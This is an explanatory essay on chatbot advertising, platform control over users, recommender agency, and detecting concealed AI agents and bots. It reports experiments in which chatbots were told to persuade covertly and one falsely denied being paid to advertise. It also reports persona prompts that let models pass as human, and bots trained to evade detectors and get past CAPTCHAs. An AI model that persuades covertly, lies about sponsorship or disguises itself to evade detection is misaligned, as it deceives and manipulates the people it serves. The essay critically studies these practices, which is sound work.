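Readers can learn to skip an advertisement that is visibly separate from the search results beside it, but a chatbot can put one in the same sentence as its advice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot to test whether people would notice. Their software identified the conversation's topic, built a profile of the user from the chat, randomly picked one of ten products that suited the topic, and instructed the language model to work it into the reply.

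The researchers recruited Americans online for what they described as a study of a chatbot's personality, and analysed results from 179 of them. Participants used a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one with the same kind of ads and a small "Sponsored" link below each reply with an ad. Each version used either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or its more capable GPT-4o, making six groups of about 30 people. Everyone spent roughly half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter.

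Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant saw the chatbot mention the online course sites Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed it had picked them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and no more than four people clicked on it. Many more asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no, which in Burr and colleagues' terms turned a nudge into a deception.

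In one study, participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when the answers contained unlabelled ads than when they contained none. Some mistook the product links for references. When asked about advertising, many called the practice manipulative. In their summary for general readers, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) conclude that such chatbots "influenced people's choices about products". The study supports this only indirectly, because the researchers coded what participants wrote about being influenced and did not observe anyone choosing between products. The differences between groups are also uncertain, since each group had only about 30 people.

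### A test with real choices

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured people's choices. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large Kindle catalogue, and participants would receive the book they picked. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

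| How the software promoted sponsored books | Share choosing a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

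A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books. The rate rose sharply when the researchers told the model to persuade. Telling it to hide that it was persuading made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as on the search page.

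The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, too little to rule out chance. Labelling may well have helped a little, but most of the effect clearly remained. Some participants may not have taken in the labels, since the detection score rose to only 35.1%. Others presumably knew that the chatbot was promoting a book and still found its case convincing.

It is less clear whether the participants were worse off. Each could keep the book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and hardly at all in the search group. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest. A real advertiser may pay the most to promote a product that people would not otherwise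 choose, so the experiment could understate the harm.

Chatbots also steer conversations when nobody is selling anything. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that users followed the system's lead in 18.3% of turns and resisted it in 24.6%, while the other 57.1% contained no attempt to steer. Both the attempts and users' willingness to follow them increased over time. The percentages do not show whose interests the steering served, since even an offer to turn an answer into a table counts as steering and may be what the user needs.

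### How chatbots label advertising now

In ChatGPT, OpenAI does not openly do what these experiments tested. In February 2026, it began showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans, eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads do not influence answers and are "always clearly labeled as sponsored and visually separated from the organic answer". They normally appear below the reply with the advertiser's name and logo, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot alter its replies.

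This arrangement is closer to the chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first than to the one that argued for them. Users can see the label and the position, but they must rely on OpenAI's promise that its systems keep the answer independent. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) noted widespread speculation among users that ChatGPT's answers already contained paid placements. Those users had no obvious way to find out whether this was true, though their suspicion is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

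The label also leaves out how the system chose the ad. OpenAI uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of conversation, run an auction among advertisers and place the winning ad, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). If personalisation is on, the system can also draw on the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. The "Sponsored" label shows that an advertiser paid, but not which remark earlier in the chat led to the ad.

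OpenAI's rules and formats for ChatGPT ads have changed quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August, when OpenAI admitted some ads in those two categories, it had revised its advertising rules four times since March. In October it confirmed a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a September test that went further, with ads that open a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The user knows when clicking who the agent's principal is. But a sponsored agent can argue for a product at length, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment that kind of argument influenced people even when they had seen a warning.

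Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot since 2023, and Google and Amazon also show them in their AI services. Tang and Shin point out that Meta uses what people tell its AI tools to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. A "sponsored" label on such an ad would not show that a chat on another service had prompted it. Tang and Shin add that US consumer regulations require companies to disclose advertising, so an unlabelled paid recommendation would be a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

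ChatGPT users who dislike the ads can pay for a more expensive plan, or turn the ads off on the free plan and get fewer free messages a day. This is more choice than many platforms offer.

### What is wrong with this kind of influence?

All communication influences people, so anyone who objects to a particular influence has to explain what makes it wrong. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, collected the reasons that philosophers and computer scientists have given. Influence may be secret, cause harm, weaken people's agency or depend on breaches of their privacy. It may also serve somebody else's interests, or give one group power over another. The paper distinguishes hiding the aim of influence from hiding the means. A user may know that a site is meant to keep people watching, for example, but not that it does so by recommending videos increasingly sympathetic to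 a conspiracy theory.

Most of these reasons concern what happens between the software and one person. The woman in the video example could complain that the recommender exploited a weakness, and the participant who asked about payment could complain of a lie. Both complaints would hold even if the platform had no other users. This view fits ordinary ideas about lying and manipulation, and it identifies who was wronged.

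Individual complaints about this hidden influence are often small, which makes the case against it harder to press. Research on targeted online advertising has mostly found that a single ad is unlikely to change a given person's behaviour, and someone who buys a slightly worse kettle is not seriously harmed. Facebook's users had good reason to object that nobody had asked them, but none of them lost much by writing one fewer cheerful word per thousand.

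The structural argument accepts that individuals can have complaints and adds a concern about power. If a change to a feed sways one voter in 200, almost every voter could truthfully say that it had no effect on them. Among ten million voters, however, it would sway 50,000, and the feed's owner would choose the direction. Kramer and colleagues made a similar point about their own tiny effects, which at Facebook's scale would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

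On this view, the power is objectionable even if the owner uses it gently, because the people subject to it have no say in it. They also cannot find out how great the power is, because the owner holds the data. Even a suspicion that software is steering other citizens gives people a reason to stop taking one another's arguments seriously. The effects also reach people who never use the platform. For example, if a badge on a shopping site steers buyers towards the site's favoured sellers, a shop elsewhere may close, even though every buyer was content with the purchase.

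Consent does not resolve this objection, because each user can agree only for themselves. Disclosure does not resolve it either, because if Facebook published every rule behind its feed, the hidden agency would largely disappear but Facebook would still write the rules. The structural complaint is therefore mainly about inadequate stakeholder empowerment, while much of the individual complaint is about hidden agency.

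The structural argument has weaknesses too. It is hard to show that a feed decided an election, and the voters above are invented. The obvious remedies also tend to concentrate power further. A company that filled its feeds with whatever was good for people would have even more control over them, and many would trust a government even less with that job. The claim that such software barely influences individuals rests on research into targeted ads, but Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books from 22.4% to 61.2%. If chatbots can have that much influence on costlier decisions than a free e-book, the individual complaints will no longer be small.

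A common reply to both arguments is that people want software to select things for them. No one can look through millions of videos, and a program that removes the worst options saves people time. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people often give up some agency willingly, as when they follow a recipe. Salvi and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, and many of Eslami and colleagues' participants came to accept Facebook's filtering.

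The reply is right that selection is not wrong in itself, but it does not show that people accept the aim behind a particular selection. Someone who asks an estate agent for a shortlist of houses still wants to know whether a seller paid to be on it. Satisfaction is also poor evidence of acceptance when people do not know what the software is doing. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study rated answers highly even though they contained hidden ads. Even if users are informed and content with their own feeds, which some platforms let them adjust, that does not settle who should decide what everyone else sees.

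## How do people lose control over the systems that affect them?

People can lose control over a platform even when they know that software is acting on them and why. The company may suddenly change a rule, suspend an account without giving a reason or leave an unfair rating uncorrected. Users may have too much to lose by leaving, and some of the people affected never joined, so they can't opt out by closing an account.

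eBay's business sellers have met most of these problems. Curchod, Patriotta and colleagues (2019), in *Working for an Algorithm*, interviewed 77 of them in France and Belgium. Buyers rate each seller from one to five on four points, such as how accurate the description was and how quickly the item was sent off. The results are public, and eBay also uses them to order its search results and to suspend sellers who stay below its standard. Every seller in the study had received more than 1,000 ratings, at least 95% of them positive, so the researchers expected to hear about good experiences. Instead they heard a great deal about anxiety.

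### Rules that change without notice

A seller of industrial equipment complained that eBay did not explain its changes or announce them in advance. Others told the researchers that eBay never asked for their views. In France, eBay withdrew the fee for listing an item and later brought it back, which can disrupt a small shop's pricing. A company has some reason to keep certain changes quiet, since announcing a fraud check early helps fraudsters, but this reason hardly applies to fees.

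Conditions can also change while the written rules stay the same. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe a paid content moderator they call Fiona. When she applied, the company told her the work might be slightly challenging and showed her samples. She then had to review gruesome videos from the war in her home country, and could not withdraw her consent to that part of the job. By contrast, a therapist in the same study who labels records of severe mental illness can refuse a session that is too distressing, and her company gives her another.

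### Decisions without reasons

One eBay seller had been locked out for a month when the researchers spoke to them. An employee had told the seller by phone that eBay's staff could do nothing, and the seller complained that "nobody can give me a rational explanation". Other sellers described replies that seemed automated and quoted the rules without answering the question.

Sellers who aren't told why they were suspended don't know how to respond. A seller who learns that late parcels caused the suspension can change couriers, and one who learns that eBay has mixed up two accounts can point out the mistake. Curchod and colleagues had only the sellers' side of these disputes, and eBay may have suspected fraud that it did not want to discuss. But the sellers were in a good position to know whether anyone had given them an explanation.

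### Ratings that sellers cannot correct

On eBay at the time, buyers could leave negative ratings for sellers, but sellers could not leave them for buyers. One seller pointed out that sales could drop because a postman forgot to leave a card. A jeweller sold an item at auction for €19.90, but the buyer then wanted it for €9.90 and threatened a bad rating. Some sellers phoned unhappy buyers and claimed that most agreed to withdraw the rating. Sellers therefore needed the buyer's agreement to get a rating changed.

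The arrangement protects buyers, who pay strangers for goods they have not seen and could not rely on ratings if sellers could delete the bad ones. Curchod and colleagues accept that the market needs sellers to be more visible than buyers. But the ratings that give buyers a voice also give them power over sellers, so empowering one group of stakeholders can weaken another. An independent check on disputed ratings would keep most of the benefit for buyers, and it would have given the jeweller a way to appeal.

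### Exit that costs too much

A seller who moves from eBay to another site leaves those thousands of ratings behind and has to build a new reputation. An antique dealer told the researchers, "You become a prisoner of eBay." The sellers also described the alternatives as less well known and slower to pay.

Forty-one of the 77 sellers described efforts to regain some control. A few founded associations, and some of these reached the top management of eBay France, but none lasted more than a few months. Members had little time, and many sellers feared that eBay would retaliate. Most found it more useful to manage their buyers, for instance by blocking suspicious accounts or writing stricter terms of sale. This prevented some bad ratings but did not change eBay's rules.

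The researchers chose busy and successful sellers, which makes it hard to dismiss the sellers' complaints as those of people who were bad at the job. The same choice left out sellers who had given up on eBay, so the study shows why people stayed but not how those who left had fared.

### People who never joined

Katie, another of Ajmani and colleagues' interviewees, used to label data on mTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. She stopped after a task that involved tagging photos of border crossings, because she realised somebody could use her work for a purpose she opposed. She could at least refuse the task, but anyone in the photos presumably had no mTurk account and no idea that strangers were labelling them.

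Writers also lose control when companies train AI models on public text. Maddie, a researcher at a non-profit organisation, realised that her research blogs had probably become training data and that she had no say in it. OkCupid's users in 2016 could at least have marked an answer as private, but people have no such setting when their words or picture reach a system through somebody else.

### League of Legends: from player juries to automated bans

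In the online game League of Legends, control moved from users to the game's maker, Riot Games, over several years. *When Code Governs Community* (Kou and Gui, 2017) traces this change through 320 discussions on the game's forum and 13 announcements by Riot Games.

From 2011 to 2014, players judged one another in a system called the Tribunal. When enough people reported a player for abuse, the Tribunal opened a case. Several other players separately read the evidence and voted to punish or pardon, or skipped the case. If a majority voted to punish, the Tribunal suspended the account and sent its owner a link to the case.

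Riot still wrote the rules, chose what evidence the judges saw and did not disclose how many judges a case needed. It also gave each judge an accuracy score based on how often their votes matched the majority. But players had real power over verdicts. In one case, Riot asked the whole forum whether to uphold a suspension and promised to lift it if the community disagreed. Of 6,961 voters, 5,813 wanted the player punished.

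In 2014 Riot announced that it was "temporarily" putting the Tribunal into maintenance, and an automated system replaced the players who had served as its judges. Riot said the software had learned to recognise bad behaviour partly from the Tribunal's old records, which included those players' verdicts.

In 117 of the 159 discussions that Kou and Gui collected from the automated period, players asked for the Tribunal to be brought back. Players objected that software could not understand the context of a remark, that they no longer knew how it reached its decisions, and that a player could ruin hundreds of games without punishment by staying silent in the chat. These numbers overstate how widespread the discontent was, because the researchers found the discussions by searching for "Tribunal", a word that people who were happy with the new system had little reason to use. Kou and Gui also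 suspect that players who had never had a say would have accepted automation more easily.

Riot had good reasons to replace the Tribunal with an automated system. In Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018), an employee called the Tribunal slow and "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially while judges earned an in-game reward for each successful penalty. The automated system could punish someone in less than 15 minutes. But the reward was Riot's own idea, and the company could have removed it and kept the judges. It could also have let players review disputed bans, as some on the forum proposed.

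The honour system, in which players praise one another after a match, already existed in the Tribunal's time and now runs alongside the automated penalties, although Noriega and colleagues describe it as the latest stage. A player's honour level now affects more than it used to. According to Riot Games' */dev*, a series of posts by the game's developers, the level has moved up and down with a player's recent behaviour since an update in 2025. A player with a low level now loses some of the chat channels. Players vote, but Riot decides what each level means and which penalties lower it.

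In 2026 Riot Games began to ban people from playing, not just from chatting, for severe abuse in chat. Riot said in a */dev* post that it made the change because players had complained that the old penalty was too mild and because it was confident in its detection models. Many players probably welcomed the decision, but they had no vote on it.

### What twelve people tried, and what stopped them

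Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including Fiona, Katie and Maddie, about "secondary stakeholders". These are people who influence AI systems, for example by writing or labelling data, but have no direct contract with one. The team spoke to three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, and sorted their experiences into three types.

| Type | What they tried | What stopped them |
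|---|---|---|
| Reluctant data contributor | Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, wanted to keep her community's posts out of AI training | She could only accept the use of the data or leave the community |
| Unsupported activist | Katie campaigned for shorter consent forms, and Fiona set up a support group for moderators | The work took time and energy from people already under strain |
| Well-intentioned practitioner | Maddie wrote articles to tell people how companies use their data | She could not tell whether the articles reached anyone whose data she used |

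Some efforts succeeded. Sean, who builds farming tools, asked farmers what they needed, had them try his model and improved it before release. He could do this because he could meet the farmers. Maddie could not meet everyone behind a large public dataset, and thought platforms should let each person opt in or out. Sabrina believed companies already knew how to do this but would not, because "they don't have to".

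Ajmani and colleagues conclude that people need information first, then a chance to consent, then some power over the result. Sabrina's case shows why information alone is not enough. She knew exactly what was happening to her community's posts, while many of her fellow moderators did not, but she was no more able to stop it than they were.

Twelve interviews can show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is. The participants came from advocacy mailing lists, moderators' forums and researchers' chat groups, where people with complaints are easy to find. The study's definition of "stakeholder" is also narrower than the usual one, because it covers only those who influence a system. A taxi driver who loses fares to Uber would not count, because he contributes nothing to Uber's software.

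### A ladder of participation

Ajmani and colleagues based their three steps on a scale from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), in which Arnstein graded participation by how much power citizens had over the outcome. She was writing about American programmes to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, where officials often praised participation but made the decisions themselves. The platform examples below are illustrations, and some are invented.

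| Rung | What people get | On a platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A seat on a committee that exists to win their support | A user panel that the company recruits to praise a finished plan |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their attitudes instead of their problem | A course on coping with bad reviews for sellers who dispute them |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no channel for a reply | Valve's help pages on its cheating bans |
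| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no promise that it will matter | A survey about new rules |
| 5. Placation | A chance to advise, while others decide | A user council that the company may overrule |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiation with those in power | A sellers' association that agrees fees with the company |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the votes on some decisions | The Tribunal's verdicts |
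| 8. Citizen control | Full management | A site that its members run |

Arnstein argued that when officials consult citizens but do no more than ask for their opinions, participation is a "window-dressing ritual". Citizens have taken part, and officials can show that they went through the required motions. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials who had drawn up a plan without the residents told a large and mostly hostile crowd that the meeting was itself an example of participation. To prove it, they asked for a show of hands on each item, such as a health clinic. Ajmani and colleagues call the same practice in AI projects "participation-washing". If a company surveys its users and then does what it had already planned, they may be worse off than if it had not asked, because the company can claim their support.

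Consultation sometimes changes a decision. Planners in Denver thought poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that those stores also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit services instead. The residents had no power to insist on this, so the outcome depended on the planners' willingness to listen.

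Arnstein's ladder works best when applied to one decision at a time. When League of Legends had its Tribunal, players stood near the top of the ladder for verdicts but near the bottom for the rules, so an average of the two would be inaccurate for both. Arnstein also warned that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, which matters on a platform where buyers and sellers want different things. A higher rung also does not guarantee better decisions, and a player wrongly suspended by the Tribunal was little better off for having been judged by other players.

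### Reachability: can a user bring an item to the top?

Control over a recommender is hard to sort into levels because nobody votes on what it shows. Each user influences it through their ratings. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) developed a way to measure the limits of that influence in *Recommendations and User Agency*. They call an item reachable for a user if some allowed change in that user's own ratings would make the system recommend it.

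They studied a common type of recommender that describes each item, and each user's tastes, by a list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Suppose a site has three films and uses two numbers, one for comedy and one for adventure:

- Film A is (1, 0), all comedy.
- Film B is (0, 1), all adventure.
- Film C is (0.4, 0.4), a bit of both.

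A user with tastes (a, b) gives film A a score of a, film B a score of b, and film C a score of 0.4a + 0.4b. The site recommends the film with the highest score. For film C to win, both of these must hold:

0.4a + 0.4b > a  and  0.4a + 0.4b > b

For film C to rank first for a user with tastes a for comedy and b for adventure, its score of 0.4a + 0.4b would have to exceed both a and b, the scores of the other two films. Adding these two conditions gives 0.8(a + b) > a + b, which is impossible if neither taste is negative. Even for someone who likes both genres equally, with tastes (1, 1), film C scores only 0.8 and the others score 1 each. No change in anyone's ratings can bring film C to the top, although nobody has banned it and the site may be predicting tastes quite accurately. If film C's numbers were (0.6, 0.6), it would score 1.2 for that same user and appear first.

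The condition on tastes matters because a user with tastes (−1, −1), who dislikes both comedy and adventure, would score film C at −0.8 and the others at −1. Film C would then rank first as the least bad option. When tastes can take any value, an item can rank first for somebody only if it is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the items. Film C is a corner of the triangle that the three films form, but only users with a negative taste could reach it.

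In practice, users cannot directly set the numbers that represent their tastes. They rate films, and the system recalculates the numbers. Dean and colleagues therefore define a user's recourse as the share of unseen items that the user could reach by changing their ratings, and availability as the share of items that at least one possible user could reach. They also measure how far a user's ratings would have to move, since a user may be able to reach an item only by giving ratings that contradict their real tastes.

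One study used about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the recommendation site MovieLens to test which films users could reach. When the system described each film with 16 numbers, only about 60% of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were. The quick test used can miss reachable films, so the true shares may be higher. The films that failed it tended to be less popular. Their makers could lose control too, because a film that the system never recommends gets few new ratings and so may stay unrecommended.

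To fully steer a recommender that represents each film as a list of numbers, a user must be able to change at least as many ratings as there are numbers per film, and the rated films must be different enough from one another. Users with short histories therefore had more recourse in models with fewer numbers per film, while users with long histories had more in the complex models. When users could respond only to five new films, five random films gave them slightly more recourse than the five the system expected them to like.

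The method requires access to the model, and its exact results hold only for recommenders of this type, in a single round in which nobody else's ratings change. For other systems, Dean and colleagues suggest trying many possible sets of ratings, which can prove that an item is reachable but not that it is unreachable.

### Empowerment as a number of bits

A more general measure comes from research on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information that an agent could send through its actions to what it later perceives. They treat the world between the action and the perception as a noisy telephone line and ask for its capacity:

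empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action and S is the later state as the agent perceives it. I(A; S) is their mutual information, or how much an observer could learn from the state about which action led to it. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The result is in bits, and one bit means the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes.

A feed with a settings menu makes a simple illustration, though Klyubin and colleagues did not apply the measure to feeds:

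| What the settings do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four settings reliably produce four different feeds | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Four settings produce only two different feeds | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Four settings all produce the same feed | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| Two settings produce the chosen feed nine times in ten, and otherwise the other one | about 0.53 bits |

The third row describes a menu that makes people feel they have control when they don't. The fourth shows that an unreliable setting is worth much less than a reliable one. A setting that produced the chosen feed only half the time would be worth nothing.

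Other software on a platform can raise or lower a person's measured empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment in a world where a robot is also acting, and the result depends on how the robot behaves. On a feed, for example, a user's settings would achieve less if the recommender soon drifted back to its old choices, even if the available settings stayed the same.

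A little evidence suggests that people care about this kind of control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. The participants were doing a control task, though, and someone scrolling through a feed may not want control at all.

Empowerment measures what a person could do, whether or not they know they can do it. A Facebook user in 2013 who had never heard of the "Most Recent" setting would have the same empowerment as one who used it daily. Reachability also doesn't account for what people know, since a film may be reachable through a set of ratings that no user would think of trying.

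Neither measure shows whether people benefit. If a video site offered the woman who wanted to learn history four different feeds of celebrity clips, her empowerment would be 2 bits even though none of the feeds included a documentary. If every documentary were reachable, she might still have to spend an evening rating films before one appeared.

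## Can people or detectors recognise a concealed agent?

People are bad at recognising a concealed agent from what it writes. Automated detectors can do much better when they have data that other users never see, such as how a visitor's browser behaves, but agents can avoid many of the signs that detectors rely on. Even a fairly accurate detector may flag more people than agents on a platform where most accounts belong to people.

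### Five minutes with a person and a program

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with modern language models and released their first results in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time. The judge knew that one of the two was a program, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person.

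The participants were 126 students and 158 people from an online survey site. Some models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received a persona, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. The results below come from Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

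| Program | Persona | Length of chat | Judges who took it for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
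| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

When judges had to decide which of two conversation partners was human, they chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Some judges may not have tried very hard, since 23% of them picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

The persona instruction made a large difference, so a model doesn't automatically pass for a person, but an operator needs to write the instruction only once. Judges mostly made small talk and tended to believe a partner was human if it made typos, didn't know things or wrote informally, all of which an operator can ask a model to do. The students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus, so members of a close community may be better than strangers at recognising an agent.

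Judges in a Turing test have an advantage over most people on a forum because they know that a program is present and can ask it anything they like.

### Judging articles and accounts

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on whether a person or a language model had written a news article. Participants could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of the six models, some of which were small enough to run on a good home computer. People who considered themselves experts in the subject were more accurate. Accuracy fell after about 30 articles, which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue. However, participants made only about two judgements each on average, so few can have judged that many articles.

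In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues tested people in a more realistic setting, using data from DartPost, a working social network that researchers had built for experiments. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots promoting opinions on four topics, such as a wealth tax. The bots' software had learned by trial and error to spread its message without alerting an automated detector. Participants used the site for five days and reported accounts they suspected of being bots, with a bonus for accuracy.

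Participants reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots and 35 were people. They missed the other 38 bots. Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of the 30 accounts reported once, 14 were bots, compared with six of the seven reported four times. Nobody told participants whether their reports were right, and they did not improve over the five days.

Only 86 of the 225 participants actively used the site, so the network was quieter than a real one. The software had also learned when to post, like and follow, which is a different skill from writing like a person. People may well be worse at recognising accounts run by language models.

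### What automated detectors measure

Text is the most obvious signal. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their prose is usually more predictable to another language model than a person's is. A single post is often too short to judge, so the detector in *TRACE-Bot* (2026) scores every post from an account and uses the average, spread and extremes of those scores, along with the share of suspicious posts. But this signal weakens as models write more like people. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found consistent differences between real and generated posts on X, but they were smallest for models with extra training on human examples. In 2023, detection software already failed on posts from the ChatGPT-run Twitter botnet. Many people also use chatbots to polish their own messages, so machine-written text no longer shows that a software agent sent it.

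An account's history includes its age, how often it posts and whom it follows. Crude bots often had new accounts and few followers, and posted frantically. Some detectors also examine the network around each account, and they have achieved F1 scores of 85–95% on older collections of bots. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) with recall (the share of bots that the detector flags).

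*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) tested such detectors on simulated accounts that were run by language models and formed realistic connections with one another. F1 scores fell to 60–70%, and to 46.5% in one test with a small language model. These scores are a better guide to current performance than the older ones, but the researchers designed the accounts to evade detection. Accounts on a real platform may be easier to detect if their operators are careless, or harder if they are skilled.

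Posting around the clock can reveal a program, because people have to sleep. A program on a timer may also post at very even intervals. Irregular timing is much weaker evidence that a person is typing, because an operator can easily add random delays, and the DartPost bots had learned to vary how often they posted.

A visitor's browser behaviour is currently the strongest signal. An agent may send the same user-agent string as Chrome but differ from a person's browser in other ways, such as the list of supported encryption methods it sends when opening an encrypted connection. The contents and order of that list are typical of particular software. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to test sites protected by common defences, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Some agents got past every defence,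 but the researchers could tell all six from people, and from one another, by combining details of their connections, page requests and browsers. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to recognise, probably because the altered details did not match the rest.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also recorded how agents moved the mouse and typed. One test page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. A person has to move the pointer there, but an agent that reads the page's code may find the button without doing so. By combining all their signals, they identified six agents, human visitors and older kinds of crawler with 100% accuracy. After only three page requests, the F1 score was just over 60%.

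Both studies used known agents on sites built for the purpose. A detector trained on six agents may not recognise a seventh, or newer versions of those six. Only the website receives these signals, so people arguing with an agent on a forum can't see them. The signals identify software but not its purpose, so a spammer's agent may look the same as a personal agent ordering a book.

Coordination can expose accounts that look normal individually. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that opened in January 2026 for software agents only. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more than other accounts' did, so a search for copied text would probably have missed them.

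The 12-second gap later disappeared, and other high-volume accounts appeared with different timing. An operator can also spread the work over many accounts that each post a little. He and colleagues note that every account may then stay within the normal range while the group follows a plan. Real people coordinate too, for example when a campaign group asks its members to post on the same day.

### Why half of the flagged accounts may be human

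Suppose that 50 of a platform's 1,000 accounts are software agents. A detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people, so it flags 45 agents and about 48 people. About half of the flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector classifies almost 95% of all accounts correctly.

In general, the share of flagged accounts that really are agents is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

where p is the share of accounts that are agents, c is the share of agents that the detector catches, and w is the share of people it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

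| Agents per 1,000 accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 51% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

A test in which half the accounts are bots can make a detector look more dependable than it would be in use. La Gatta and colleagues report a precision of 51.3% for a detector that labelled every account a bot, so about half the accounts in the comparison must have been bots. On DartPost as a whole, bots made up 26% of accounts. Their most precise method, which combined several detectors with people's reports, reached 87.1%. If it wrongly flagged people at the same rate across the whole site, its precision would fall to roughly 70%.

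If 50 of 1,000 accounts are agents, a detector that catches 90% of them could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of people for nine out of ten flags to be right. A second check can also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 41 agents and two people would fail both, but real checks are rarely so independent. People and detectors on DartPost mostly flagged different accounts, which is promising, but adding people's reports to the best combination of detectors raised its precision only from 83.1% to 87.1%.

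The problem hardly arose in the UK's vaping consultation, because about three-quarters of the responses came from bots. With that share of bots, even the detector in the example would be correct for about 98% of the responses it flagged.

### What a false accusation costs

On a platform with 100 million human users, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them flags five million people. The harm depends on what the platform does to a flagged account. An extra CAPTCHA takes most people a few seconds, but a suspension can cost an eBay seller their income for as long as it lasts.

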